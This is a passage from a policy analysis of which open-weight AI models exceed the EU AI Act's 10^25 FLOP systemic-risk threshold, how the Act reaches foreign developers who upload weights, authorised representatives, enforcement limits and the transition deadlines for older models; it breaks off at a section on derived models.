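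Pangu Ultra is a general-purpose model near the threshold, but Epoch AI's entry records no public release of its weights. Without evidence of a release, it does not count as an open-weight model above the threshold. Huawei also has a mixture-of-experts version with 718 billion parameters. If it activates the same share of its parameters as DeepSeek-V3, about 40 billion are active, and it would need 42 trillion training tokens to cross the threshold. It is therefore probably below the threshold, whether or not its weights are public.

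### OpenAI, Amazon and Arcee

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is a mixture-of-experts model with about 120 billion total parameters. Even if it activated a tenth of them, as Nemotron 3 Ultra does, it would need 139 trillion training tokens to cross the threshold.

The model is clearly below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. On generous assumptions of 12 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens, pre-training took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI could also have trained it on private text from a much larger closed model, and the compute used to write that text would count. But to supply the remaining compute, a closed model with 200 billion active parameters would have had to write about 18 trillion tokens, which is an implausibly large amount.

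Amazon's Ergo is much closer. Amazon published the weights on 1 December 2026, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, labels the model as having 1.1 trillion parameters with 55 billion active. That is the same active count as Nemotron 3 Ultra, with twice as many parameters in total:

D = 10^25 / (6 × 5.5 × 10^10) ≈ 3.0 × 10^13, or 30 trillion tokens

Ergo could easily be on either side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Its pre-training took 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP if Amazon used 20 trillion tokens, as Nvidia did, and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP if it used 40 trillion.

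Trinity Large, a smaller model from the American start-up Arcee AI, has 400 billion parameters. At 20 trillion training tokens, it would cross the threshold only if more than 83 billion of those parameters, or about 21%, were active. None of the large mixture-of-experts models above activates close to that share, so Trinity Large is probably below the threshold.

### How far behind the closed models are they?

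Raschka measured how many days each open-weight model was behind closed models. He counted from the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, to the date the open-weight model's weights became public. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points. It was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

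These gaps grow by one day each day until someone publishes better weights. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and Moonshot had been offering it as a service since late October. The gap at release has shown no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and K3 was 95. The measure leaves out models that companies use only internally, so the gap to the strongest existing models is probably larger.

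Epoch AI's own capability index gives a slightly larger figure. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

The gap in cybersecurity is wider. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The analysis came out before K3.1 Pro's weights were public. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covered earlier models and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven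 months before them. For most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One likely reason is that developers train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. Raschka's three-month estimate may therefore be too low.

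K3.1 Pro's results vary in the same way. Moonshot reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users' sessions went, it was first among open-weight models but 13th overall, according to a Chinese news report (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

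Training compute only partly tracks capability among these models. The strongest open-weight model overall was probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but GLM-5.3, the open-weight leader on cybersecurity in October, was probably trained with less. In tests that Epoch AI published that month, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

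### Where each model stands

None of these models is clearly above the threshold, unlike Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B. The estimates below cover pre-training only, and ranges correspond to 20 to 40 trillion training tokens unless the table gives another basis.

| Model | Active parameters | Crosses at (tokens) | Estimate (FLOP) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Clearly below |
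| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24, including K2 | Clearly below |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and V3.2 | 37 billion, if unchanged from V3 | 45 trillion | At least 3.9 × 10^24, if built on V3 | Clearly below |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 76 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24, at 36 trillion tokens | Clearly below |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17 billion | 98 trillion | 2.0–4.1 × 10^24 | Clearly below |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10 billion | 167 trillion | 1.2–2.4 × 10^24 | Clearly below |
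| gpt-oss-120b | At most 12 billion, assumed | 139 trillion | At most 2.9 × 10^24 | Clearly below |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion, dense | 23 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 | Uncertain, probably below |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B | 35 billion | 48 trillion | 4.2–8.4 × 10^24 | Uncertain, probably below |
| GLM-5.1 | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 4.8–9.6 × 10^24 | Uncertain, probably below |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 | Uncertain |
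| Amazon Ergo | 55 billion | 30 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 | Uncertain |
| Pangu Ultra (no release of weights recorded) | 135 billion, dense | 12 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | Uncertain, probably above |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 1.2–2.5 × 10^25 | Uncertain, probably above |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 16 trillion | K3's total plus further post-training | Uncertain, very probably above |
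| None | – | – | – | Clearly above |

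## When are downloadable weights placed on the EU market, and who answers for a foreign developer?

Moonshot, a Beijing company, releases Kimi K3's weights for free. If K3 was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Moonshot has all the duties that come with a systemic-risk model, because the AI Act applies to whoever first supplies a model in the EU, regardless of where the supplier is based or what it charges. The European Commission considers that uploading weights to a public repository counts as supplying them in the EU. A developer can try to exclude the EU in its licence, but it is doubtful whether this avoids the duties while people in the EU can still download the weights. The Commission has few direct ways to enforce the Act against a developer with no office, assets or customers in the EU.

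### How the definitions apply to an upload

Four provisions determine who is responsible. Article 2(1) applies the rules to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including one established outside the EU. Article 3(3) defines a provider by whether it places the model on the market under its own name. Under Article 3(9), placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other parts of Articles 2 and 3 but did not change these four provisions.

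In its Guidelines, the European Commission gives the first upload of a model to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market" as an example of placing it on the market. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository is the provider, so Hugging Face, the best-known such repository, is not the provider of the models that other companies publish there.

A company that pays another to train a model is the provider if it releases the model under its own name. When a consortium has a model developed, the coordinator is usually the provider, though the consortium itself may be.

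A model is placed on the EU market when it is first supplied there, so if a developer opens a hosted service to EU customers and publishes the weights later, the date that counts is when the service opened. Later versions may not count as new models. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission treats all versions that a developer derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if they have new names. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so on this reading Moonshot placed it on the market with K3, no later than July 2026.

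A developer can also place a model on the EU market without publishing its weights, for instance by building it into a chatbot or mobile app that people in the EU can use. A developer that bars Europeans from downloading a model but runs it in its own European app has therefore still placed it on the market. Internal use counts too, if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope.

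### When is a free release a commercial activity?

The European Commission confirms that a commercial supply can be free of charge and that an open-source release "can constitute a placing on the market". However, the release counts only if it happens in the course of a commercial activity, a term the Act does not define.

The phrase comes from EU product law. The market surveillance regulation (European Union, 2024) defines making a product available in almost the same words. For guidance on the concept, the Commission refers developers to the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules. The usual reading, given in a product safety guide by the trade association EDANA, is that a commercial activity means providing goods in a business-related context, and that a non-profit organisation may qualify if it operates in such a context. The Blue Guide leaves this to a case-by-case judgement that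 considers how regularly the supplier provides the product and what the supplier intends. In principle, occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not count as commercial activity.

Companies will rarely escape the Act on this ground. Moonshot publishes weights for free but also sells access to its models, and Nvidia makes the chips that people need to run such models. A licence that forbids commercial use, such as Mistral's for Mistral Large 2, doesn't help the developer either, because the test concerns the developer's activity, not what users may do.

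Universities have a better argument that the Act does not cover their models. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university that lets anyone use its model for any purpose would struggle to meet the word "solely", but it could still argue that it did not act in a business context. A footnote in the Guidelines gives this some support. In it, the European Commission explains that it set aside several small models it had used as examples when consulting on the threshold for general-purpose models. Academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, so they were unrepresentative of the models that the Act should cover. The argument weakens if the university releases models regularly, works with a company on them or sells a hosted version.

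The rules probably don't apply to a volunteer group that publishes one model, by analogy with the hobbyists in the Blue Guide, but they probably do apply to a foundation that regularly publishes models for companies to build on and charges for support.

Few such groups could reach the systemic-risk tier anyway, because 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million in GPU time at the rate DeepSeek reported for V3. The most likely exception is a publicly funded consortium, and the definition of a provider expressly includes public authorities.

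### Can a licence keep a model out of the EU?

Under the Guidelines, a model reaches the EU market when a company outside the EU builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. The developer that supplied the model to the company is normally the provider, even if it had no part in the sale. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for the EU, the company that sells the product becomes the provider of the model.

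That would be a heavy burden for the product company if the model had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The company would have to notify the Commission, report the training compute, evaluate the model and summarise training data it had never seen. It would probably also breach the licence. In practice, careful businesses treat a clear exclusion as a warning not to use the model in the EU at all.

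A narrower restriction in Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 withholds rights to the multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. It covers Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, which are both multimodal, but expressly does not apply to end users of products that contain the models.

Because of this exception, the clause probably doesn't count as an exclusion under the Guidelines. Meta permits an American company to build Llama 4 into a product and sell that product to people in France. The clause therefore excludes some European licensees but not use of the model on the EU market, so Meta would remain the provider. The clause may still serve another purpose, such as reducing Meta's exposure to other European laws.

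Tencent's licence for many of its Hunyuan models goes further and forbids using or distributing the models or their outputs in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. An American company that sold a Hunyuan-based product in France would break these terms. They are much closer to the clear exclusion that the Commission describes.

Even a clause like Tencent's may not keep a model off the EU market if the file stays on a public repository. The Commission's rule on exclusion covers a developer that first supplies its model outside the EU. If uploading the file counts as supplying the model in the EU, the developer has already placed it on the market there, and the rule doesn't apply.

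The developer's best argument is that it never offered the file to the EU. The European Union's Blue Guide (2022) applies product rules to a website that directs its offer to the EU market and includes a system for ordering and shipping. According to EDANA, a supplier makes a product available in the EU only if it intends the product for end use there. A licence that forbids use in the EU is strong evidence that the developer had no such intention. The Commission's passage on exclusion also requires only that the exclusion be clear and does not mention blocking downloads.

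The argument against the developer is that people in the EU can download the file in seconds. Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022), a law firm's note on the guide, highlights a passage that treats physical delivery of an online order to a customer in the EU as "irrefutable confirmation" that the product is on the EU market. A completed download looks like the digital equivalent, but unlike a seller who has the customer's address, a developer may never learn who downloaded its model.

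The other signs that authorities use for online shops help little with free weights. Baker McKenzie (2023) lists delivering to the EU, accepting payment from EU customers and using EU languages. The repository delivers a free file everywhere, nobody pays for it, and English is an official EU language.

The developer's conduct is therefore likely to matter more. Some repositories let developers approve each request for access. A developer that refuses requests from the EU has a good case that it has not placed the model on the EU market. That case is poor if the developer asks for the user's country and then approves EU requests, whatever its licence says. If the developer only includes a clause excluding EU users on an open download page, its case is somewhere in between, and only the Court of Justice can settle how strong it is.

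A developer that tries to exclude the EU through its licence can end up worse off if the exclusion fails. The European Commission denies the open-source exemptions to releases that unfairly discriminate by country of origin, so a licence that excludes the EU loses them. If the model still counts as placed on the EU market, the developer has all the ordinary duties, including appointing a representative, even if the model was trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP.

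A developer loses nothing in this respect by including the clause if it could not use the exemptions anyway. No systemic-risk model qualifies for them. Llama 4 does not qualify either, because Meta's licence limits the number of monthly users, which the Commission gives as an example of a disqualifying term.

The table applies the Guidelines to the main cases. It assumes that the supplier acts commercially.

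| What happens | When does the model reach the EU market? | Who is the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer uploads weights with no limit on where people may use them | At the upload | The developer |
| A developer opens a service to EU customers and uploads the weights later | When the service opens | The developer |
| A company outside the EU obtains the model there and sells a product containing it in the EU; no exclusion | When the product goes on sale in the EU | The developer |
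| The same, but the developer has clearly excluded the EU | When the product goes on sale in the EU | The company selling the product |
| A developer excludes the EU in its licence but uses the model in its own EU app | When the app becomes available in the EU | The developer |
| A person in the EU downloads an excluded model for private use | Unclear | The developer if the upload counts; otherwise nobody |

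In the last case there may be a model in use in the EU for which nobody has any duties under Chapter V.

### What an authorised representative does

Article 54 sets out what the representative of a provider outside the EU must do. The provider's written mandate must cover these tasks, and the provider must enable the representative to carry them out:

- checking that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and fulfilled its duties under Article 53 and, for a systemic-risk model, Article 55;
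- keeping the documentation and the provider's contact details available to the authorities;
- giving the AI Office, on a reasoned request, the information it needs to judge whether the provider complies;
- cooperating with the authorities in any action on the model, including when it is part of someone else's product.

The AI Office and national authorities may contact the representative instead of the provider, or contact both. The Office can therefore send questions about a Chinese model to a firm in Dublin or Berlin, in an EU language and under EU law.

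Article 54 requires the authorised representative to verify, for example, that the provider has evaluated its model, but not to carry out the evaluation. Stephenson Harwood's *The Role of the Authorised Representative under the EU AI Act* is therefore right that the representative is more than a "mailbox", but it goes a little too far in arguing that the representative must step into the provider's position to ensure compliance.

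The representative must end the mandate if it considers, or has reason to consider, that the provider is breaking the Act, and must immediately tell the AI Office that it has done so and why. The AI Office can therefore learn of suspected breaches from someone who has seen the provider's documents. Representatives may be cautious about accepting clients because they can't ignore signs of a breach. Article 54 sets no deadline for finding a replacement, but a provider that carried on without one would have trouble arguing that it still complied.

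Friedl (2025) warns in a law firm's note that if a foreign developer doesn't appoint a representative, the authorities can restrict or prohibit its model and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Foreign developers of open-source models don't have to appoint an EU representative unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier. This exemption makes practical sense because much of a representative's work is checking, storing and handing over technical documentation, which exempt developers don't have to prepare. The Act treats their published weights and information as sufficient transparency. Publication doesn't replace testing a dangerous model or reporting incidents, so the AI Office needs someone to contact once those duties apply. The drawback of the exemption is that nobody in the EU has to answer questions about the developer's copyright policy or training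 summary.

A foreign developer must appoint its EU representative before release, so Moonshot needed one by July 2026 if K3 was above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If an open-source model crosses the threshold through later training, its developer would need a representative from then on, but Article 54's deadline for appointing one would already have passed.

### Which developers have appointed one?

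For most foreign developers, there is no public record of who, if anyone, represents them in the EU. Article 54 doesn't require anyone to announce an appointment, and the representative shows its mandate to the AI Office only on request. DeepSeek has no publicly known representative, but that is weak evidence that it has broken Article 54, because it could have appointed one privately and may not need one. It is easier to work out which developers should have a representative.

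| Developer | Model | Is a representative necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Yes, if above the threshold, which is probable |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | Yes, unless its Irish company counts as the provider |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | Yes, if the provider is the American company |
| xAI | Grok-2 | Yes, if the provider is the American company |
| Amazon | Ergo | If above the threshold, or if the licence does not qualify as open-source |
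| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | If above the threshold, or if the release does not qualify as open-source |
| DeepSeek | R1 | No, if the release meets the open-source conditions |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | No, because Mistral is French |

The American companies' 2024 models fall under the transition period, so the duty to appoint a representative is not yet due for them. Meta's Llama licences name Meta Platforms Ireland as the licensor for users in the European Economic Area, so Meta could argue that the Irish company is the provider and needs no representative. If the American parent is the provider, it could appoint the Irish company as its representative.

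Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, reports that no Chinese developer of large models had signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content by early August. About 190 organisations had signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The only Chinese company it names is the computer maker Lenovo. The labelling code covers a different part of the Act from the code for general-purpose models, so the absence of Chinese developers doesn't show that they lack representatives.

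### What can the Commission do about a developer with no EU presence?

The Commission formally has the same powers over a developer in Beijing as over one in Paris. It can demand information, evaluate the model, require measures up to and including a recall, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the maximum fine is never below €15 million, a company with no European revenue can still face a substantial fine.

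These powers may work only against a company that has reason to comply. If a developer with no European office ignores a request, the Commission has no premises there to search. To collect an unpaid fine, it would need property in the EU to seize or a foreign court willing to help. The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office new inspection powers, but these cover business premises in the EU and concern AI systems, not models as such.

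A recall is even less promising, because the developer can delete its own download page but not other people's copies. The Commission can't switch off a model that runs on a company's own hardware either. Huxiu reports that European companies like Chinese open-weight models partly because foreign governments can't switch them off.

Most people who hold copies have no duties under Chapter V. The European Commission says the rules on general-purpose models bind only the provider. For example, an employer that gives its staff access to a model already on the EU market does not have to check whether the model complies. Ordinary product law also covers importers, who bring a product in from outside the EU, and distributors, who pass it along the supply chain, according to the EU's product safety guidelines. If the model rules included those roles, a repository or cloud company might have to refuse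 a model whose developer had no representative.

A foreign developer may be beyond the reach of EU enforcement even when the businesses that distribute and use its model are not. Hugging Face, for example, has an office in Paris and could remove a file that the Commission considered unlawful. Copies would remain, but the model would be harder to find and less respectable to use. However, the Commission's power to require measures under Chapter V is directed at providers. Chapter V would not oblige a host that is not a provider to remove the file, though the host might do so voluntarily or under another law.

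The Commission has more power over a developer's own chatbot. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the AI Office supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with the powers of a market surveillance authority. It can restrict access to a website as a last resort against a serious risk, and it can impose daily penalties for defying its orders. These powers are for enforcing the rules on AI systems, so the AI Office could not use them just because a developer had failed to evaluate its model under Article 55. But a company that earns money from European users of its chatbot has a reason to stay on good terms with the AI Office.

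The Commission can act against cloud services mainly when the developer has excluded the EU. A company that takes a model released with that exclusion and builds it into a product for European customers becomes the model's provider, so the Commission can pursue it directly. If the developer has not excluded the EU, it remains the provider, and a European cloud company that merely hosts the model does not take over the developer's duties. A clear exclusion can therefore give the Commission a European company to pursue instead of only a foreign developer.

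Business customers may prove more important than hosts. Under Article 25(4), a company that sells a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, must have a written agreement with the supplier of the AI model inside it. The agreement must specify the information and technical help the company needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. For recruitment software, these rules apply from 2 December 2027. A developer that doesn't respond to requests from Europe could then lose those customers, even though its weights are free.

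European demand makes this pressure real. Huxiu reports that Siemens is integrating Alibaba's Qwen models into industrial software through a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business, and that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. Some of the article's legal analysis is unreliable because it equates 10^25 FLOP with roughly 70 billion parameters, but its examples show that European companies pay for services built around Chinese models. Customers may also become warier. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators and national authorities are concerned that companies are unknowingly taking on significant risks.

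The Commission's influence therefore depends mostly on how much business a developer has or wants in Europe. Meta, Nvidia and Amazon have far too much business there to ignore a decision. Alibaba has some, through its cloud customers. Moonshot and DeepSeek could more easily leave a fine unpaid, although they would risk losing corporate customers and EU access for their hosted services.

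## What applies to models released before 2 August 2025?

Meta, Nvidia and Mistral have until 2 August 2027 to make their large 2024 models comply with the AI Act. Article 111(3) sets that date for any general-purpose model that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025. xAI probably has the same deadline for Grok-2, although it published the weights after the cutoff. Moonshot gets no extra time for Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026.

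### A delay, not an exemption

Article 111(3), as reproduced on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, requires providers of models released before 2 August 2025 to "take the necessary steps in order to comply" with their obligations by 2 August 2027.

Under Article 111(3), the rules will cover Llama 3.1 405B in August 2027 even if Meta never changes the model. By contrast, Article 111(2) covers most high-risk AI systems that are already on the market when the high-risk rules start. The Act applies to these systems only if their design later changes significantly, so a company that leaves such a system unchanged may never have to comply.

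The final text of the 2026 amendments leaves Article 111(3) unchanged (Council of the EU, 2026). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note published after the amendments took effect, still gives August 2027 as the general deadline for older models.

The deadline depends on when a model reached the EU market, not when the developer trained it. Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, but there is no record that it released the weights. If Meta released them today, and had not already supplied the model in the EU another way, it would immediately have the duties for systemic-risk models.

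### When is a later version the same model?

Developers compress, merge and retrain their models, so it is hard to tell when a new version counts as a new model. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its "large pre-training run", the training on a large amount of data that gives the model its general capabilities. Anything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, is still the same model. The Commission applies Article 111(3) to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle", so a version released in 2026 can have the 2027 deadline if its base model was on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

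DeepSeek built R1 on V3's pre-trained weights, so the two count as one model, first released in December 2024. DeepSeek has until August 2027 to bring that model into compliance. The same deadline applies to V3.1 and V3.2, which DeepSeek released after 2 August 2025, if it built them on V3's weights. The deadline matters little for these models, because their training compute is well below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

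V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as V3, so DeepSeek almost certainly had to pre-train it separately. DeepSeek's duties for V4-Pro already apply. It has published a training summary for V4, which is included in *GPAI Training Transparency*, a list of such summaries by the AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group.

Llama 3.1 legally counts as three models because Meta pre-trained the versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters separately. Each model includes the fine-tuned versions that Meta made from it. Meta released all of them in July 2024, so they have the later deadline. The later deadline would also apply to a future improved version of the 405-billion-parameter model if Meta built it on the same pre-training run.

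Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) is more cautious. The law firm finds support in the Guidelines for the view that a provider's updates keep the later deadline, but it considers the guidance incomplete and advises companies to assess each case as a whole. This caution is reasonable because the Guidelines do not bind the courts. But the firm is probably too hesitant about the Commission's own position, since the Commission refers to its lifecycle rule in the same passage that explains the deadline.

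### Can a developer keep the later deadline by updating an old model?

Open Future, a European think tank, warns in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that providers might present new versions as incremental updates and so extend their grace period.

Every version of a model released before 2 August 2025 has the same fixed deadline of 2 August 2027, so a developer that starts using the loophole in December 2026 gains eight months at most. During that time, the rule allows the developer to release much stronger versions without complying for them.

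According to Clifford Chance, an earlier draft of the Guidelines would have limited this by treating a provider's update as a distinct model if it used more than a third of the original training compute. The final version applies that test only to changes made by other companies.

For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, just before the cutoff, and K2.5 in January 2026. It trained K2.5 on 15 trillion tokens, almost as many as it had used for K2. If K2.5 started from K2's weights, this additional training was far more than a third of K2's, so K2.5 would have been a new model under the draft.

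The final text can be read either way on whether K2.5 is a new model. The Commission treats "any subsequent development" of the original run as part of the same model, which seems to include K2.5. But a run on 15 trillion tokens that also teaches the model to understand images looks like a large pre-training run in its own right, and a new large pre-training run starts a new model. The Commission gives no size at which further training becomes a new pre-training run. Treating K2.5 as a new model fits the purpose of the rule better, because otherwise a developer could repeat all of pre-training and still call the result an update.

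The loophole would matter most for an old model just below the threshold. Qwen2.5-72B took about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If Alibaba trained it further and the total passed 10^25 FLOP, it would become a systemic-risk model. On the Commission's wording, Alibaba could still wait until August 2027 to comply. The Guidelines do not address models that cross the threshold during the transition period.

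Leading developers have had stronger reasons to train new models than to keep the later deadline by updating old ones. DeepSeek and Moonshot gave up that deadline when they moved to much larger models with V4 and K3. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that GPT-5.2, a closed model, is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model.

Outsiders often won't be able to check such statements, because developers don't have to publish which pre-training run a model came from. Even the Commission may need time to decide. Before enforcement began, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was still assessing which newer models had immediate duties.

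### Is publishing Grok-2's weights a new release?

xAI launched Grok-2 as a hosted service on 13 August 2024 and published the weights in late August 2025, about three weeks after the cutoff. If the launch of the service put the model on the EU market, xAI has until August 2027. If only the upload did, xAI has had all the upper-tier duties since then, and the Commission has been able to fine it for breaches since August 2026.

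The service most likely came first in the EU too. xAI offered Grok-2 to paying subscribers of X, a social network that operates in the EU. People in the EU could therefore use the model before 2 August 2025, unless xAI withheld it from European subscribers until after that date.

Publishing the weights would then be a new way of supplying a model that was already on the market, and only the first supply counts as placing it on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Guidelines applies this to any method of supply, including a programming interface, a download or a cloud service. The lifecycle rule supports the same conclusion, because xAI did not create a new model by uploading an old one.

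There are two arguments on the other side. First, the European Commission lists the first upload to a public repository as a separate example of placing on the market. Read alone, that could mean that each release route has its own first placing date. Second, under the Blue Guide, which covers ordinary product law, placing on the market concerns each individual item, so a toaster made in 2026 does not take the release date of the first toaster of its type.

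Neither argument is convincing for AI models. The examples in the Guidelines can't override the definition they illustrate, which refers to the first supply of a model. If every copy counted separately, each download of Llama 3.1 405B after the cutoff would be a new placing on the market, and Article 111(3) would protect almost no providers.

Under the Act's definitions, publishing the weights of an existing model does not count as a new release. Grok-2 therefore very probably has the later deadline, provided that xAI offered it in the EU before 2 August 2025. A rule designed around risk might well treat publishing the weights as a new release, because it changes the model's risks.

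### What must providers of old models do by August 2027?

The European Commission does not require providers to retrain a model released before 2 August 2025, or to make it "unlearn" particular material, if this is impossible for past actions. The same applies if information about the training data no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. The provider must disclose and justify these cases in its copyright policy and training summary.

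The European Commission's *General FAQ* on training summaries allows gaps only if the provider could not fill them "despite best efforts". If Meta no longer had records of some websites it collected for Llama 3.1, it could say so and explain why, but it could not just leave the section blank.

This relief mainly concerns training data and copyright. Providers of systemic-risk models released before 2 August 2025 must still meet all their other duties, including technical documentation and risk mitigation, by 2 August 2027.

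Some of these obligations are hard to apply to an older open-weight model. Article 54 requires a foreign provider to appoint its representative *before* placing the model on the market, which is impossible for a model released in 2024. The sensible reading is that the provider must make the appointment by August 2027. Meta can still evaluate Llama 3.1 405B because the weights have not changed, but new safeguards will not reach existing copies.

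Deleting a model's download page before the deadline would probably not free a developer from its obligations, because the Commission's definition of a lifecycle includes use as well as availability, and people would go on using their copies. But neither the Act nor the Guidelines specifies what obligations a provider has for a model it has withdrawn.

### Is notification of an old model already due?

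A provider normally has two weeks to notify the Commission that a model meets the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B met it in 2024, before the duty existed. The texts don't explicitly state when Meta must notify the Commission, but August 2027 is the more plausible deadline.

Article 111(3) covers "the obligations laid down in this Regulation", which include notification. The European Commission (2025) went further in its questions and answers on the Act, writing that the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to older models. If the Act does not apply to a model until then, its provider does not have to notify the Commission yet. In the Guidelines, the Commission asked providers to notify it promptly in August 2025 only about models they intended to release after the cutoff.

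The case for an earlier date depends on the difference between a model's status and its provider's duties. The Commission has been able to decide on classification since 2 August 2025, and a model above the threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities whatever its age. The Commission learns of such models through notification, so postponing it leaves the Commission without official information about some of the largest ones. Article 111(3) also requires providers to have complied *by* August 2027, which means they must start earlier, whereas according to the Commission's answer, the Act applies *from* that date.

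Early notification would be useful for these reasons, but they don't create a duty that overrides the transition period. It is less clear whether the two-week notification period runs before or after 2 August 2027. A provider that waits until 16 August could argue that its duty began on 2 August. But Article 111(3) requires compliance by 2 August, so notifying by then is safer.

### Models in training on the cutoff date

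A model that was still in training on 2 August 2025, or finished but unreleased, does not get the later deadline. The European Commission expected providers that planned to release such a model as a systemic-risk model to notify it within two weeks, by 16 August 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, was released on 7 August, five days too late for the transition period, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025).

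The Commission offered these providers flexibility instead of a fixed extension. Providers that expected difficulty complying were to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply, and the Commission promised particular consideration to companies releasing their first systemic-risk model. It also planned to take into account that few outside organisations could yet evaluate such models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that do not comply.

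### Which models have the later deadline?

The table includes the open-weight models that exceed or may exceed the threshold. The first four reached the EU market in 2024, assuming xAI offered Grok-2 there at launch.

| Model | First supplied | Above 10^25 FLOP? | Upper-tier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | Yes | Due by 2 August 2027 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 14 June 2024 | Yes | Due by 2 August 2027 |
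| Grok-2 | 13 August 2024, as a service | Very probably | Due by 2 August 2027 if offered in the EU before the cutoff; otherwise already due |
| Mistral Large 2 | 24 July 2024 | Probably | Due by 2 August 2027, if above |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Probably | Already due, if above |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | July 2026, as part of K3 | Very probably | Already due, if above |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | Uncertain | Already due, if above |
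| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | Uncertain | Already due, if above |

The two models clearly above the threshold, Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B, both have until August 2027 to comply. For the newer models, it is unclear from public information whether the upper-tier duties apply. Until August 2027, the Commission can therefore enforce those duties for an open-weight model mainly if the provider has notified the Commission, if the Commission can establish the training compute itself, or if it designates the model.

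## Does a model built from an over-threshold model count as well?

A model built from an over-threshold model usually does not count as a systemic-risk model. Someone who fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B and publishes the result almost never takes on duties under Chapter V. The exception is a modification that uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. Different rules apply to a model that only learns from another model's answers. Its developer can leave out the compute used to train that other model, so the new model can stay well below 10^25 FLOP even if the other is far above it.

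### The one-third test

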